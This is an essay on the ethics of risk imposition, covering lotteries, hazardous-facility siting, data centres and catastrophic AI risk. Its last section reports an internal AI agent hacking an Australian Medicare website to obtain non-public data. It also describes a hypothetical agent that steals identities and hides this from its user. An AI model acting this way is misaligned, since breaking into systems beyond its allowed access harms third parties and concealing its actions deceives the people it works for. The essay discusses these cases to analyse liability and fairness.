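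Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who act for society should follow "higher standards of rationality" than in their private affairs. Amartya Sen answered that these standards need not include the independence axiom. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), which describes the exchange, sides with Sen because Harsanyi's assumptions prevent society from being more averse to risk than its members.

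An official who prefers B to A need not keep tossing the coin whenever someone loses. If it lands heads, her choice between letting Ann die and tossing again looks like the original choice between A and B, so her preference may seem to require another toss. But Ann has now had her chance, and Tom could fairly complain if the official ignored the result.

The official can even keep the independence axiom if she counts how a death came about as part of the outcome. Ann dying after a fair toss is then a different outcome from Ann dying because the official picked her. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) accepts that an arbitrator may rationally prefer a public toss if people care about procedures, but not a secret one. It also accepts tosses that break ties or stop a biased arbitrator from favouring someone, but doubts there is any other reason to toss a coin.

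Preventing bias is a very good reason to use a lottery, even if it is perhaps the only one. Officials who decide who will face a danger may have friends, voters or employers to please, but they cannot influence the toss of a fair coin.

### A chance as partial satisfaction of a claim

The philosopher John Broome explains the fairness of lotteries in terms of claims. If several people have claims to a good, he thinks fairness requires satisfying the claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose Ann and Tom have fallen off a boat, and the only lifebuoy can hold just one of them. They have equal claims to it, but the only way to give them equal amounts is to give it to neither. A lottery partially satisfies each claim by giving each person an equal chance instead of an equal share.

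If Ann's claim were twice as strong as Tom's, Broome's theory would give her a two-thirds chance. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object to such weighted lotteries by raising the problem of how to quantify the strength of a claim, but Sharadin argues that their objection does not undermine Broome's account.

In a 1978 article, which Linnerooth (1982) quotes in *Murdering Statistical Lives*, Broome thought it wrong to value a known person's death differently from an unknown person's. He therefore does not defend lotteries by claiming that an unknown person's death is less bad. On his view, A and B involve the same loss of life, and B is better only because it is fairer.

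Having a chance of a good is not the same as receiving part of it, which is a problem for the view that a chance partly satisfies a claim. If Ann loses the draw for the lifebuoy, she drowns, just as she would have if someone had thrown it to Tom without a draw. Her chance did not keep her afloat, so it is hard to see which part of her claim it satisfied.

This is convincing if partial satisfaction means that the chance made Ann better off. But the draw may still have treated her fairly. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, also holds that lotteries are fair because they give people an equal chance that stands in for an equal claim. He discusses Brighton and Hove in England, where the authorities caused a public outcry by using a lottery to allocate school places. He prefers a lottery to an auction because a lottery excludes unjust influences. A girl who loses the draw gets no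 more schooling from having taken part, but she did not lose because her parents were poor or because the council cared less about her.

Broome's theory also has an awkward implication. *Treating Broome Fairly* points out that, for Broome, "fairness has been perfectly achieved" if every candidate gets the same amount of a good, even if they all get nothing. Letting the lifebuoy sink and both people drown would therefore be perfectly fair, and fairer than the draw, which satisfies their claims only partially. Broome can accept this because he thinks other considerations, such as saving a life, can outweigh fairness. But then the reason to throw the lifebuoy at all, and any reason to prefer B to C, must come from something other than fairness.

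### Keeney's result

Most people who impose risks do so through activities such as driving or emitting fumes, not by holding a draw to decide who will die. In these cases, whether one exposed person is harmed is often roughly independent of whether another is. Ralph Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) showed that a preference for equalising such risks has a surprising consequence.

Under A, Ann is certain to die and Tom is certain to survive. Suppose the official instead gives each of them an independent 0.5 chance of dying, as if each tossed a separate coin. The expected number of deaths is still 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. But there is a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance that both die, and the same chance that neither does.

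| Option | Nobody dies | One person dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Separate coins | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Making two independent risks of death more equal, while keeping their sum fixed, always widens the spread in the number of deaths without changing the average. Let the two chances of dying be *p* and *q*, and let their sum be *s*. The chance of two deaths is *pq*, which rises as *p* and *q* get closer and is largest when they are equal. The chance of no deaths is 1 − *s* + *pq*, which rises by the same amount.

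Now suppose the official cares only about how many people die, and let *u*(0), *u*(1) and *u*(2) be the values she gives to zero, one and two deaths. The expected value of a pair of independent risks is

(1 − *s*)*u*(0) + *s* *u*(1) + *pq*[*u*(0) + *u*(2) − 2*u*(1)].

Only the last term depends on how equal the risks are. She prefers equal risks only if the expression in square brackets is positive, which means she would rather have an even chance of two deaths or none than one certain death. She must therefore prefer C to both A and B. Keeney calls this attitude "risk prone" and shows that it conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes.

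With many people, equalising independent risks only modestly widens the spread in the number of deaths. If a million people each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody dies, a 37 percent chance that one person does, and a 26 percent chance that more do. The chance of ten or more deaths is about one in nine million. But if an official judges outcomes only by the number of deaths and always prefers equal risks between any two people, whatever happens to the others, she must also prefer a one-in-a-million chance that all million die to one certain death.

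Most people do not seem to have such preferences. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* compares the certain death of one unidentified person among *N* with an independent 1/*N* risk of death for each, and reports results suggesting that a majority are averse to catastrophes rather than inclined towards equity in Keeney's sense. This does not show that they are indifferent to equal chances. If nobody can tell who the victim will be, everyone may have the same 1/*N* chance either way, so people are choosing between B and separate coins rather than between A and separate coins.

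B also shows how to escape Keeney's result. It equalises Ann's and Tom's chances without widening the spread, since exactly one of them dies. An official who looks only at the number of deaths sees no difference between A and B, but Diamond's official does, and she may prefer B to A without also preferring C. In later work with Robert Winkler, *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, Keeney distinguished the fairness of the process from the fairness of the resulting deaths, and included both in a model alongside the loss of life. *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* examines which of six conditions of equity an official can accept at the same time in a society of two people.

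Unfortunately, B is rarely available. An engineer can hardly arrange for fumes to kill exactly one person whom nobody can identify in advance. For many hazards, the closest she can get is an independent risk for each person.

### Making risks equal and making them smaller

People generally want more of a good and a fair share of it for everyone. They also want less risk and a fair distribution of it, but these two aims can conflict. If Ann has a 10 percent chance of dying from some hazard and Tom has none, an official could make their chances equal by exposing Tom to the hazard as well, but this would not help Ann.

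An egalitarian can avoid this absurdity by requiring equal chances only when the total risk stays the same. In practice, few choices leave the total unchanged. Linnerooth imagines an oil-fired power station that will supply a distant city. Its workers will face a high risk of accidents, while each person living nearby will face a smaller risk from polluted air. Because so many people live nearby, the pollution will take more years of life in total than the accidents. The budget is enough to clean the smoke or to make the plant safer to work in, but not both. Cleaning the smoke would do more good, but improving safety would help the people in most danger.

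Radiation protection raises the same problem. Regulators usually assume that a person's risk of cancer is proportional to the dose she receives, so a given total dose causes the same expected number of deaths whether one person receives it or a thousand people share it. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board nevertheless argued for putting a higher cost on each unit of dose when the dose per person is higher. Linnerooth takes this to mean that the Board implicitly rejected preventing deaths as the goal. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa objected that people who think this way may fail to save lives that the same money could easily have saved.

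The force of Raiffa's warning depends on the numbers. If improving the power station's safety would save nine lives and cleaning the smoke would save ten, the workers have a reasonable case for going first, but not if the safety improvements would save only one. Even then, the official can address the unequal risk that remains by requiring cheap precautions, making sure that workers know the dangers and are free to refuse the job, and insisting that the company pay them more. This is harder for people who are at greater risk because of where they live, since they may not have chosen to live there.

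### Fairness and catastrophe

An official who cares about fairness can also look at how people end up. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, propose a way to do this. For each possible outcome, they find a level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be as good overall as that outcome. They then evaluate the gamble over these levels using people's own attitudes to risk.

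Suppose that, for Ann and Tom, survival is worth 1 and death 0. Bovens measures a mild aversion to inequality by averaging the square roots of people's well-being and squaring the result. If one person lives and the other dies, the equivalent level is ((1 + 0)/2)² = 0.25, so A and B are each worth 0.25 however the coin lands. C is worth either 1 or 0, which averages 0.5. Without a further adjustment for risk aversion, C ranks highest because neither person ends up worse off than the other.

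We have a reason to look at outcomes even when everyone's prospects are good. Suppose Ann and Tom can either have $40 each or toss a coin for $100. The toss is worth $50 to each of them on average, so both may prefer it. But by the same formula, giving $100 to one of them and nothing to the other is only as good as giving each of them $25. An official who accepts the formula therefore knows in advance that, whoever wins, the toss will have a worse result than giving each of them $40.

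Fleurbaey and Zuber (2025) generalise this conflict in *Universal social welfare orderings and risk*. They find that no social ranking can meet minimal requirements of fairness, rationality and respect for the preferences people have before the outcome is known. One way to avoid the conflict is to judge outcomes instead of deferring to those preferences. Another is to keep deferring to them but give up expected utility for society as a whole. A third is to let people's attitudes to risk affect how we compare their well-being even when there is no risk.

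In their 2016 article, Fleurbaey and Zuber apply their method to a generation that can pay a tax to make a catastrophe less likely for the next. Suppose the two generations are the same size and each has a well-being of 100, but a catastrophe would reduce the next generation's to 4. The catastrophe would lower their average well-being by 48. By the square-root formula, it would lower the equivalent level from 100 to 36, a loss of 64. Someone who cares about inequality should therefore be willing to pay more than a utilitarian to prevent it.

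The method can also imply paying less. If the next generation would have 400 without the catastrophe and 100 with it, the average loss is 150, but the equivalent level falls by only 125, from 225 to 100. The tax would also fall on people who expect to be poorer than their successors. Fleurbaey and Zuber reach both conclusions more generally, for cases where society is more averse to inequality than individuals are to risk.

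If the catastrophe instead struck both generations and reduced everyone from 100 to 4, the average and the equivalent level would both fall by 96. Aversion to inequality adds nothing to the case for preventing this catastrophe, because everyone would be equally badly off. The penalty for unfairness therefore applies to a catastrophe that ruins half the population but not to one that ruins everybody.

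### When everyone dies together

In a version of C on the scale of a whole country, a single accident has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. Everyone has the same chance of dying, and either everyone dies or no one does. Someone who objects only to unequal chances or unequal outcomes has no objection to this risk. She also has no reason to prefer a world in which the accident is impossible, since people's chances are equal in both cases.

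An egalitarian may reply that some of the dead would have lost more than others. If Ann is 20 and Tom is 90, Ann loses far more years and will have had a much shorter life. That inequality is real, but if everyone in the country were the same age, the complaint would disappear and the risk of killing them all would be hardly any easier to justify.

Another reply is that the gains may be unequal even if the danger is equal. Suppose the accident would happen at a company's plant and kill the owners along with everyone else, but the owners keep all the profits in the meantime. Under Hansson's fair-share condition, the others could then demand their share. But the company could meet this demand by handing over some of its profits, and everyone would still have a one-in-ten chance of dying.

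The main objection to such a risk must therefore come from elsewhere. One source is the size of each person's risk, which matters to contractualists and to Fletcher, whose principle calls for security to be as great as possible as well as equal. Another is what is lost when nobody survives. Under B, either Tom or Ann may live to raise the other's children, but under C both may die and leave nobody to do so.

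Economists often describe the badness of a catastrophe in terms of the spread of losses. In *Catastrophe aversion*, Treich and Rheinberger (2016) consider whether society should treat one major accident as worse than many small ones that kill the same total number of people. They understand catastrophic risk as a wider spread in the distribution of losses. C has the widest spread possible for two people with one expected death. But an official who cared only about avoiding a wide spread would also prefer A to separate coins, and would let Ann die for certain rather than risk losing both people. She would see a reason to choose B over A only if she also cared about equal chances.

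## Fair siting of hazardous facilities

A hazardous waste landfill has to be located somewhere, so its neighbours bear most of the risk, while people far away benefit from having a place to send their waste. Residents, officials and scholars have argued for more than forty years about where to put such facilities and what the neighbours should get in return. Much of that argument is about Hansson's fair-share condition, although few participants use the term.

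### Warren County and the first national studies

In 1982, residents of Warren County, North Carolina, began protesting against a landfill for soil containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The state had also considered a site in Chatham County. According to Banzhaf, Ma and Timmins (2018), officials invited residents there to take part in the decision because the site was publicly owned, but did not invite neighbours of the Warren County site, which was private land. The Warren County site was near Shocco, which had an even higher percentage of African American residents than the county as a whole and no mayor or council to represent them. Civil rights groups joined the protests, which drew national attention and helped start the environmental justice movement.

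The US General Accounting Office then studied four large landfills in the Southeast. It found that in three of the four host communities, African Americans made up between 52 and 90 percent of the population, compared with about 12 percent nationally (summarised in Been 1993, *What's Fairness Got to Do with It*). But four landfills are too few to establish a national pattern, and the Southeast has a larger African American population than most of the country.

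The first national study was the United Church of Christ Commission for Racial Justice's *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987). It compared the zip code areas around 415 commercial hazardous waste facilities with areas that had none. In areas with one facility other than a landfill, people of colour made up almost twice as large a share of the population as in areas without any. In areas with several facilities, or with one of the five largest landfills, their share was more than three times as large. The difference was slight for abandoned dumps and other uncontrolled sites. About 57 percent of African Americans and Latinos lived in an area with such a site, compared with about 54 percent of whites.

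Critics pointed out that many facilities are in cities, where more people of colour live anyway. In 2007 the church commissioned an update from researchers who used the 2000 census and better methods of matching people to sites. *Toxic Wastes and Race at Twenty* (Bullard, Mohai and colleagues, 2008) reported that people of colour were more concentrated around the facilities than earlier studies had shown. *Wasted People* (Bullard, 2007) reported racial disparities in nine of the Environmental Protection Agency's ten regions.

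These figures do not show why the facilities were there, but Been quotes some direct evidence of how officials were advised to choose sites. A consultant's 1984 report on three incinerators proposed for Los Angeles recommended keeping middle- and upper-class neighbourhoods outside a five-mile radius of the sites, because people there had better resources to fight the plan.

### Whether the facility or the neighbours came first

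Vicki Been, a law professor, argued that the early studies left out another explanation. Suppose a city builds an incinerator in a middle-class neighbourhood. House prices fall, families who can afford to move leave, and poorer families arrive because the rent is low. Twenty years later the incinerator has poor neighbours, even though nobody chose the site because poor people lived there. In *Locally Undesirable Land Uses in Minority Neighborhoods*, Been re-examined the landfills studied by the General Accounting Office and the waste sites in a Houston study to see whether siting practices, the housing market or both had produced the pattern those studies found.

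Been acknowledged that the market explanation had limits. Existing studies suggested that hazardous waste sites had only a small effect on property prices. In one, the sites lowered the value of nearby property by about 2 percent. In another, an average house was worth about $2,369 more if it was a mile further from a site, which added roughly $310 a year to mortgage payments. She doubted that such differences could turn a middle-class neighbourhood into a poor one.

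Testing her challenge requires knowing who lived near each facility when it opened. Mohai and Saha (2015), in *Which came first, people or pollution*, examined 319 hazardous waste facilities that opened between 1966 and 1995. They used the census closest to each facility's opening date to find out who lived within 3 kilometres of it. People of colour already made up a disproportionate share of these residents when the facilities opened. Afterwards white residents moved out and Hispanic and Asian residents moved in, but most of these changes had begun a decade or two before the facility opened.

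Earlier national studies had found little evidence that either siting or later migration explained the pattern. Mohai and Saha attribute this to the usual method, which compares the census tract that contains a facility with tracts that do not. Host tracts range from 0.07 to 7,521 square miles, and almost half of the facilities are within a quarter of a mile of a tract boundary. The method could therefore count a family across the road from an incinerator as unexposed and a family fifty miles away as exposed. When they applied it to their own data, most of the disparities disappeared.

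Their evidence that facilities went to places where people of colour already lived is strong, but the evidence that race mattered independently of class is more mixed than their summary suggests. After they controlled for property values, education and occupation, a larger share of black residents predicted a new facility nearby only between 1976 and 1985. A larger share of Hispanic residents did so in four of the six periods they studied. The debate about migration also continues. Depro, Timmins and O'Neil (2012) argue in *Meeting Urban Housing Needs* that the evidence on migration is mixed because of the models researchers have traditionally used.

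Whether residents arrived before or after a hazardous facility matters for deciding whom officials treated unfairly when they chose the site, but it matters less for whether the exposure is fair now. A tenant who moves in beside an incinerator gets lower rent as a kind of compensation, and she may have known about the fumes. But if she could afford nothing else, her choice is a weak reason to say she has no complaint. Hansson's principle requires that the people who breathe the fumes today get a fair share of the benefits, regardless of when they arrived.

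### Equal spread and lotteries

The legal scholar Lynn Blais argued that advocates of environmental justice have given no coherent theory of why the distribution of facilities is unfair, even if it is disproportionate. Been also found the advocates vague, but thought they were wise not to endanger their coalition by being more precise. She distinguished seven standards they might have in mind, and found that all the leading ones faced serious objections.

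The simplest standard is to spread facilities equally. If a city needs shelters for 10,000 homeless people and has a hundred neighbourhoods, each can take a shelter for a hundred people. New York City adopted "fair share" criteria in 1990 to stop any borough or community from getting more than its share of undesirable facilities.

Dividing a burden equally between neighbourhoods works for shelters, but some kinds of hazardous waste are best kept in one large facility. Even when a city can divide the burden equally, the people living nearest each facility bear more of it than everyone else. Equal amounts of pollution can also do unequal harm. In Been's example, a white neighbourhood and a black one each take an incinerator that burns 500 units of medical waste. If the black residents are in poorer health to begin with, the same smoke may hurt them more.

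Looking at landfills alone may also be misleading, because a neighbourhood with a landfill may have better parks or lower taxes than its neighbours. Been replies that a city need not add up every benefit and burden if it distributes each by a fair process. Decisions that affect everyone can go through ordinary politics, where people trade favours and form coalitions. But siting usually burdens a few people who cannot protect themselves this way, so it may need stricter safeguards.

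When only one facility is needed, a lottery can at least give each neighbourhood the same chance of getting it, which would satisfy an ex ante egalitarian. But somebody must first decide which sites are suitable enough to enter the draw, and a powerful neighbourhood can lobby for criteria that exclude it. Lotteries are also unpopular. When researchers in Austria proposed one among communities that were about equal on the criteria respondents thought important, 62 percent of respondents still rejected it as unfair.

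### Putting the burden on those who benefit

Keating's principle of matching burdens to benefits suggests that a hazardous facility should be located near the people who use it. Opponents of a plan to bury America's spent nuclear fuel at Yucca Mountain in Nevada made this argument, pointing out that the state produces no commercial nuclear waste.

The standard works best for choosing between large areas. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* reports a survey for Nagra, the organisation responsible for Swiss nuclear waste, in which 84 percent of respondents agreed that it was only fair to store Swiss waste in Switzerland. But all of Switzerland has used the nuclear electricity, so the standard does not help to choose a village. Almost a quarter of respondents were not interested in the discussion as long as the store was not in their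 own neighbourhood.

At a smaller scale, the standard can make matters worse. People everywhere buy what a town's factories make, but the town may seem the obvious place for a dump because its factories produce a lot of waste. Such towns are often poor, and the dump would add to the pollution they already have.

Money is easier to redistribute than the danger from a hazardous facility, since everyone who benefits can contribute to a payment to the host community. One company offered every resident of Lewiston, New York, $960 a year for twenty years in return for permission to expand a landfill. Many advocates of environmental justice object that such offers pay poor people to take risks that richer people can afford to refuse. Been compares this objection with laws that stop poor people from selling their kidneys.

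When a desperate town accepts money to host a landfill, there is good reason to doubt that it has freely consented. But that doubt is not a good reason to withhold the money if the town will get the landfill anyway. A developer can partly address the concern by reducing another danger instead of paying cash, for example by cleaning up an old dump nearby, which would give residents back some of the security that the landfill takes away.

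### The Swiss survey on payment

In 1997 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee published evidence that offering payment can reduce support for a facility. They had asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste store in their community, with and without compensation. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that in a sample of 305 people, support fell from 50.8 percent to 24.6 percent when the researchers mentioned payment. In another sample of 206, it fell from 41.0 percent to 27.4 percent. The size of the offer made no difference.

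One explanation is that people who would accept the store as a civic duty stop seeing it as one when offered money. Another is that a large payment makes them suspect the store is more dangerous than they thought.

Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey (1997), in *Fairness and Competence in Democratic Decisions*, report what 206 Swiss respondents thought of seven ways to choose a site. They told the respondents that every procedure would consider only technically feasible sites.

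| Procedure | Found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Government negotiates until a community volunteers | 70.4% |
| Experts propose a site, and the host community and canton can veto it | 57.8% |
| Foreign experts decide | 34.9% |
| National referendum | 33.5% |
| Lottery | 26.2% |
| Generous payment to a community willing to accept | 20.4% |
| Store goes to the community that would pay least to avoid it | 2.9% |

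The last procedure would tend to send the waste to the poorest community, so its unpopularity is easy to understand. The low rating for generous payment is more surprising. Respondents recognised that it would give local people a lot of influence, second only to negotiation, but most did not think it was fair.

These results show what people say they would accept, not what is fair to them. A villager who turns down money for hosting a waste store may still deserve compensation if it leaks. But the results are evidence against treating payment as a substitute for other reasons. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues conclude that people accept prices only when they already consider the arrangement fair. If they are right, a developer would do better to show why the store is needed and why the site is suitable before discussing money.

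### A host's right to refuse

The two most popular procedures both let a community refuse a facility. Under Swiss law at the time, the government could not build a nuclear waste repository unless voters in both the host community and its canton approved. Wolfenschiessen, a village in the canton of Nidwalden in central Switzerland, voted in favour in June 1994. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues call this a rare success, but the canton's voters then rejected the repository.

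One reason given for Wolfenschiessen's vote on storing nuclear waste is that Swiss voters had already decided about nuclear power. In 1990, 53 percent rejected a proposal to abandon it, although voters also approved a ten-year moratorium on new plants. People who supported nuclear power were more willing to have the waste stored in their own town, and more than a third of Wolfenschiessen's citizens called accepting it a "national duty". After the national vote, opponents could no longer easily argue that the country should never have produced the waste, so they concentrated on the geology of the site.

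The other reason is that residents can veto the facility. Politicians may agree to a facility to advance their careers, but residents have a strong incentive to find out whether it is safe, since they will live beside it. Their approval is therefore some evidence of safety, though imperfect, because a town that depends on an industry may approve too easily. Been notes that neighbourhoods where many people work in an industry tend to be more willing to accept its waste.

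Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 also gives the host municipality a veto. Eurajoki's council agreed in 2000 to accept a deep store for spent fuel. The municipality already had a nuclear power station, so its residents knew the industry and benefited from it.

Hansson's equal-influence condition seems to rule out vetoes, because they could deprive everyone of the benefits. But if there are ten suitable sites, a host veto is compatible with the condition, because the waste can go elsewhere when one community refuses. The veto becomes a problem only if all ten refuse, which is possible because, as Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues point out, residents pay only a tiny part of the cost of the extra safety they demand. The waste would then stay in temporary stores, which also put people living nearby at risk.

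### Data centres

AI companies also face siting disputes over their data centres. One of the best known concerns xAI, which develops the Grok models and has data centres in the Memphis area. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, accuses xAI of running gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without the required air permits. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, the turbines allegedly emit over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, a carcinogen, every year.

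*Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Justice Department asked the court to declare that the government could end the NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's turbines. A week later the judge let the case go ahead, without deciding whether xAI had broken the law. *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that xAI had also told an appeals court that the American military relies on Grok for targeting. If it does, the turbines may benefit the whole country. That might be enough for someone who only adds up harms and benefits, but the people of Southaven are exposed to the fumes and get no more of this benefit than other Americans.

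On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that 77 percent of voters overall opposed the data centres. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so the votes took place largely where opponents had already organised and may overstate opposition elsewhere.

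Many of the voters' complaints were about how benefits and burdens were shared. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions energy bills, land use and local control. A sales tax exemption for data centres may cost Texas nearly $3.3 billion, a figure cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). A Texas organiser told Ruddock that rural voters resented politicians who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres.

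Mahoney connects the votes to the older struggle over environmental racism, in which activists demanded a say in whether polluting facilities came to their communities. The votes gave some towns that say. But if the towns that organise all refuse, companies may build in places too poor or too divided to stop them, much as the Los Angeles consultant advised. Local vetoes are therefore fair only if every possible host community has one and has the means to use it.

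### When there is no other site

The turbines in Southaven may endanger different people than the models they help power. If xAI moved the turbines to an empty desert, people in Southaven would have cleaner air, but they would be no safer from a model trained in the desert if that model could cause a catastrophe that killed people everywhere.

Several of the siting standards therefore do not apply to a catastrophic risk from AI. Nobody can spread the risk more equally when everyone already bears it, and a lottery cannot exempt anyone. A government also cannot confine the danger to the developers' customers, as it might put a landfill in the city that produces the waste, because a country that used no AI would still be exposed.

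Host consent has to take a different form when a risk covers the whole world. If a village refuses a waste store, the developer can look for another village, but if each person could refuse a worldwide risk, one refusal would stop the technology for everybody. The better model is the Swiss vote on whether to keep nuclear power, which came before any vote on where to put the waste. But voters in one country cannot consent for people in another, so even a national referendum on AI would leave most of the exposed people without a say.

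Monitoring also becomes more important when a risk is worldwide. Wolfenschiessen's voters had reason to study the waste store because they would live beside it, but each of several hundred million voters has little reason to study model safety. They need inspectors to do this for them, with access to the developers' test results and the power to halt work that looks too dangerous.

The people exposed can still claim benefits in return, although sharing the gains from AI raises its own problems. The Swiss survey suggests that people might be less willing to accept the risk if a developer offered everyone a payment before they had any say in it.

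## Whether AI developers and the public impose risks on each other

Someone who has never used an AI model could still die in a catastrophe that one causes. Under Fletcher's theory, her claim against the company that built the model depends on whether she imposes a similar risk on the company. If she does, the two are like drivers on the same road; otherwise, the company is more like the man who built a reservoir in mining country.

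Only a handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose models. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These frontier AI developers could contribute to a catastrophe in two main ways. Someone might misuse a model on a large scale, for example to make a biological weapon or shut down a city's power grid. Or people might lose control of a model that pursues aims nobody gave it.

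An AI model can harm people who are not the developer's customers, even if it is not on sale. Developers also run their most powerful models internally, mainly to speed up their own research. Ramakrishnan points out that this internal use, or the theft of a model, can create serious risks.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself) hacked into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. It had failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency before it retrieved some from the Medicare site, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12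 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency in charge, until 10 September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Services Australia still needed several days to investigate and confirm the vulnerability.

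This risk was nonreciprocal because Services Australia was not running anything that might break into OpenAI's computers, and the security flaw in its portal did not endanger OpenAI. Under Fletcher's theory, OpenAI should therefore pay for the investigation even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

A survey found a similar imbalance across many risks from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

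The experts used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for addressing it. They rated only risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163. Answers counted as a consensus if at least 90 percent were within one point of the median and more than 60 percent equaled it.

For nearly every risk, the median vulnerability was 4 or 5 both for AI users and for "affected stakeholders", a group that includes members of the public who don't use AI. Developers of general-purpose models typically got 3 or 4. In responsibility, developers and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, got 4 or 5, while affected stakeholders got 2 or 3 for most risks. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. A catastrophe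 could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

These ratings are only indirect evidence about who endangers whom. The researchers defined responsibility to include the ability and duty to reduce a risk as well as a role in causing it, which may be why governments scored so high. Experts who volunteer for such a survey may also worry more about AI than their colleagues do.

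The mismatch does not show that developers act wrongly either. Saeri and colleagues note that the public is also the group most vulnerable to plane crashes and nuclear accidents, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators are mainly responsible for preventing them. Mandatory standards and liability give companies in those industries reasons to protect the public. The researchers consider comparable rules for AI "nascent or absent".

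### Developers would die too

A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the developers who built the model, but that doesn't mean the public imposes this risk on them. Developers who lose control of a model are like a man who lights fireworks in a crowded lift. He may burn to death along with the other passengers, but they aren't doing anything dangerous, and he would be in just as much danger if they all got out. By contrast, two pilots sharing airspace impose risks on each other, because each would be safer if the other stayed on the ground. A terrorist who misuses a model does endanger its developers, but most members of the public don't do this.

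It still matters that AI developers share the danger. They have a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill them too, and their willingness to carry on is some evidence that they think the risk is worth taking. But they may value the potential gains more than other people do, and that does not entitle them to risk other people's lives, just as it does not entitle Keating's climber on Everest to do so.

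Developers face the same danger as the public only in the largest disasters. In the Delphi study, they were vulnerable to lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation rather than the direct harms that users and the public face.

### Rival developers

AI developers impose risks on one another. If one company lost control of a model, the model could ruin or kill the people at the others. This is much like the risk that two aircraft in the same airspace impose on each other, so on Fletcher's theory one company should recover from another only for negligence. The public, however, is like the people on the ground, who bear the risk from aircraft without imposing a comparable one, so on the same theory it should recover even without negligence.

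Suppose five AI companies each create an independent 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The staff of each company then face a 3.9 percent chance that at least one of the other four causes such a catastrophe. Everyone outside the companies faces a 4.9 percent chance that at least one of the five does. The risks the companies impose on each other may cancel out in determining what they owe each other, but the risks they impose on the public add up.

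### Users who pay for it

Developers could not build such expensive models without customers, so users help to create the risk. Suppose a subscriber pays $240 a year to a company with a yearly revenue of $40 billion, and the company's work that year carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. If we divide the risk in proportion to revenue, she contributes about one chance in 17 billion. That is not trivial, because with eight billion lives at stake it amounts to about half an expected death. But she imposes only that one-in-17-billion chance of death on each employee, while the company imposes a 1 percent chance on her.

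Her payments make her more like an airline passenger. Passengers pay for the planes that fly over Jeb's farm, so they help the airline endanger Jeb, but they do not endanger the airline in return.

The claim is more plausible when applied to the risks users impose on one another. Each pays for work that endangers the rest, just as each driver endangers other drivers, so a subscriber has little basis for complaining that other people subscribe too. Since Fletcher treats taking part in a risky activity as waiving some of one's security, a subscriber's claim against the company may also be weaker than a non-user's. But she has waived little if her employer requires her to use the model, or if she could not have learned how dangerous the company's research was.

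Users also differ in how much they contribute to a harm. Someone who asks a model for help with a cyberattack is mainly responsible for the attack. In *The Case for AI Liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) describes a different kind of user, who asks an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities by sending fraudulent emails, and it hides this so well that a careful user would not notice. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that liability depend on how the user and the system interacted, but that courts can rely on strict or product liability when the system worked as a simple tool and a defect caused the harm.

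Billions of people, including nearly all young children, neither use AI models nor pay for them. As Weil points out, dissatisfied users can take their business elsewhere, but people outside the market have no such leverage. Even if users have waived some of their claims against being put at risk, non-users have not.

### Carbon emissions and infections

Ordinary people also contribute to global dangers, by burning fuel that warms the planet or by spreading infections in a pandemic. If all of these count as "risks of global catastrophe", a commuter and an AI developer impose the same kind of risk. Almost any two risks are alike under a general enough description, which is the difficulty Hurd raised for Fletcher.

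The comparison fails even if we accept the broad category, because the amounts of risk are so different. If a company with 5,000 employees creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people, that is eight million expected deaths, or 1,600 per employee, which is far more than anyone imposes on others by commuting.

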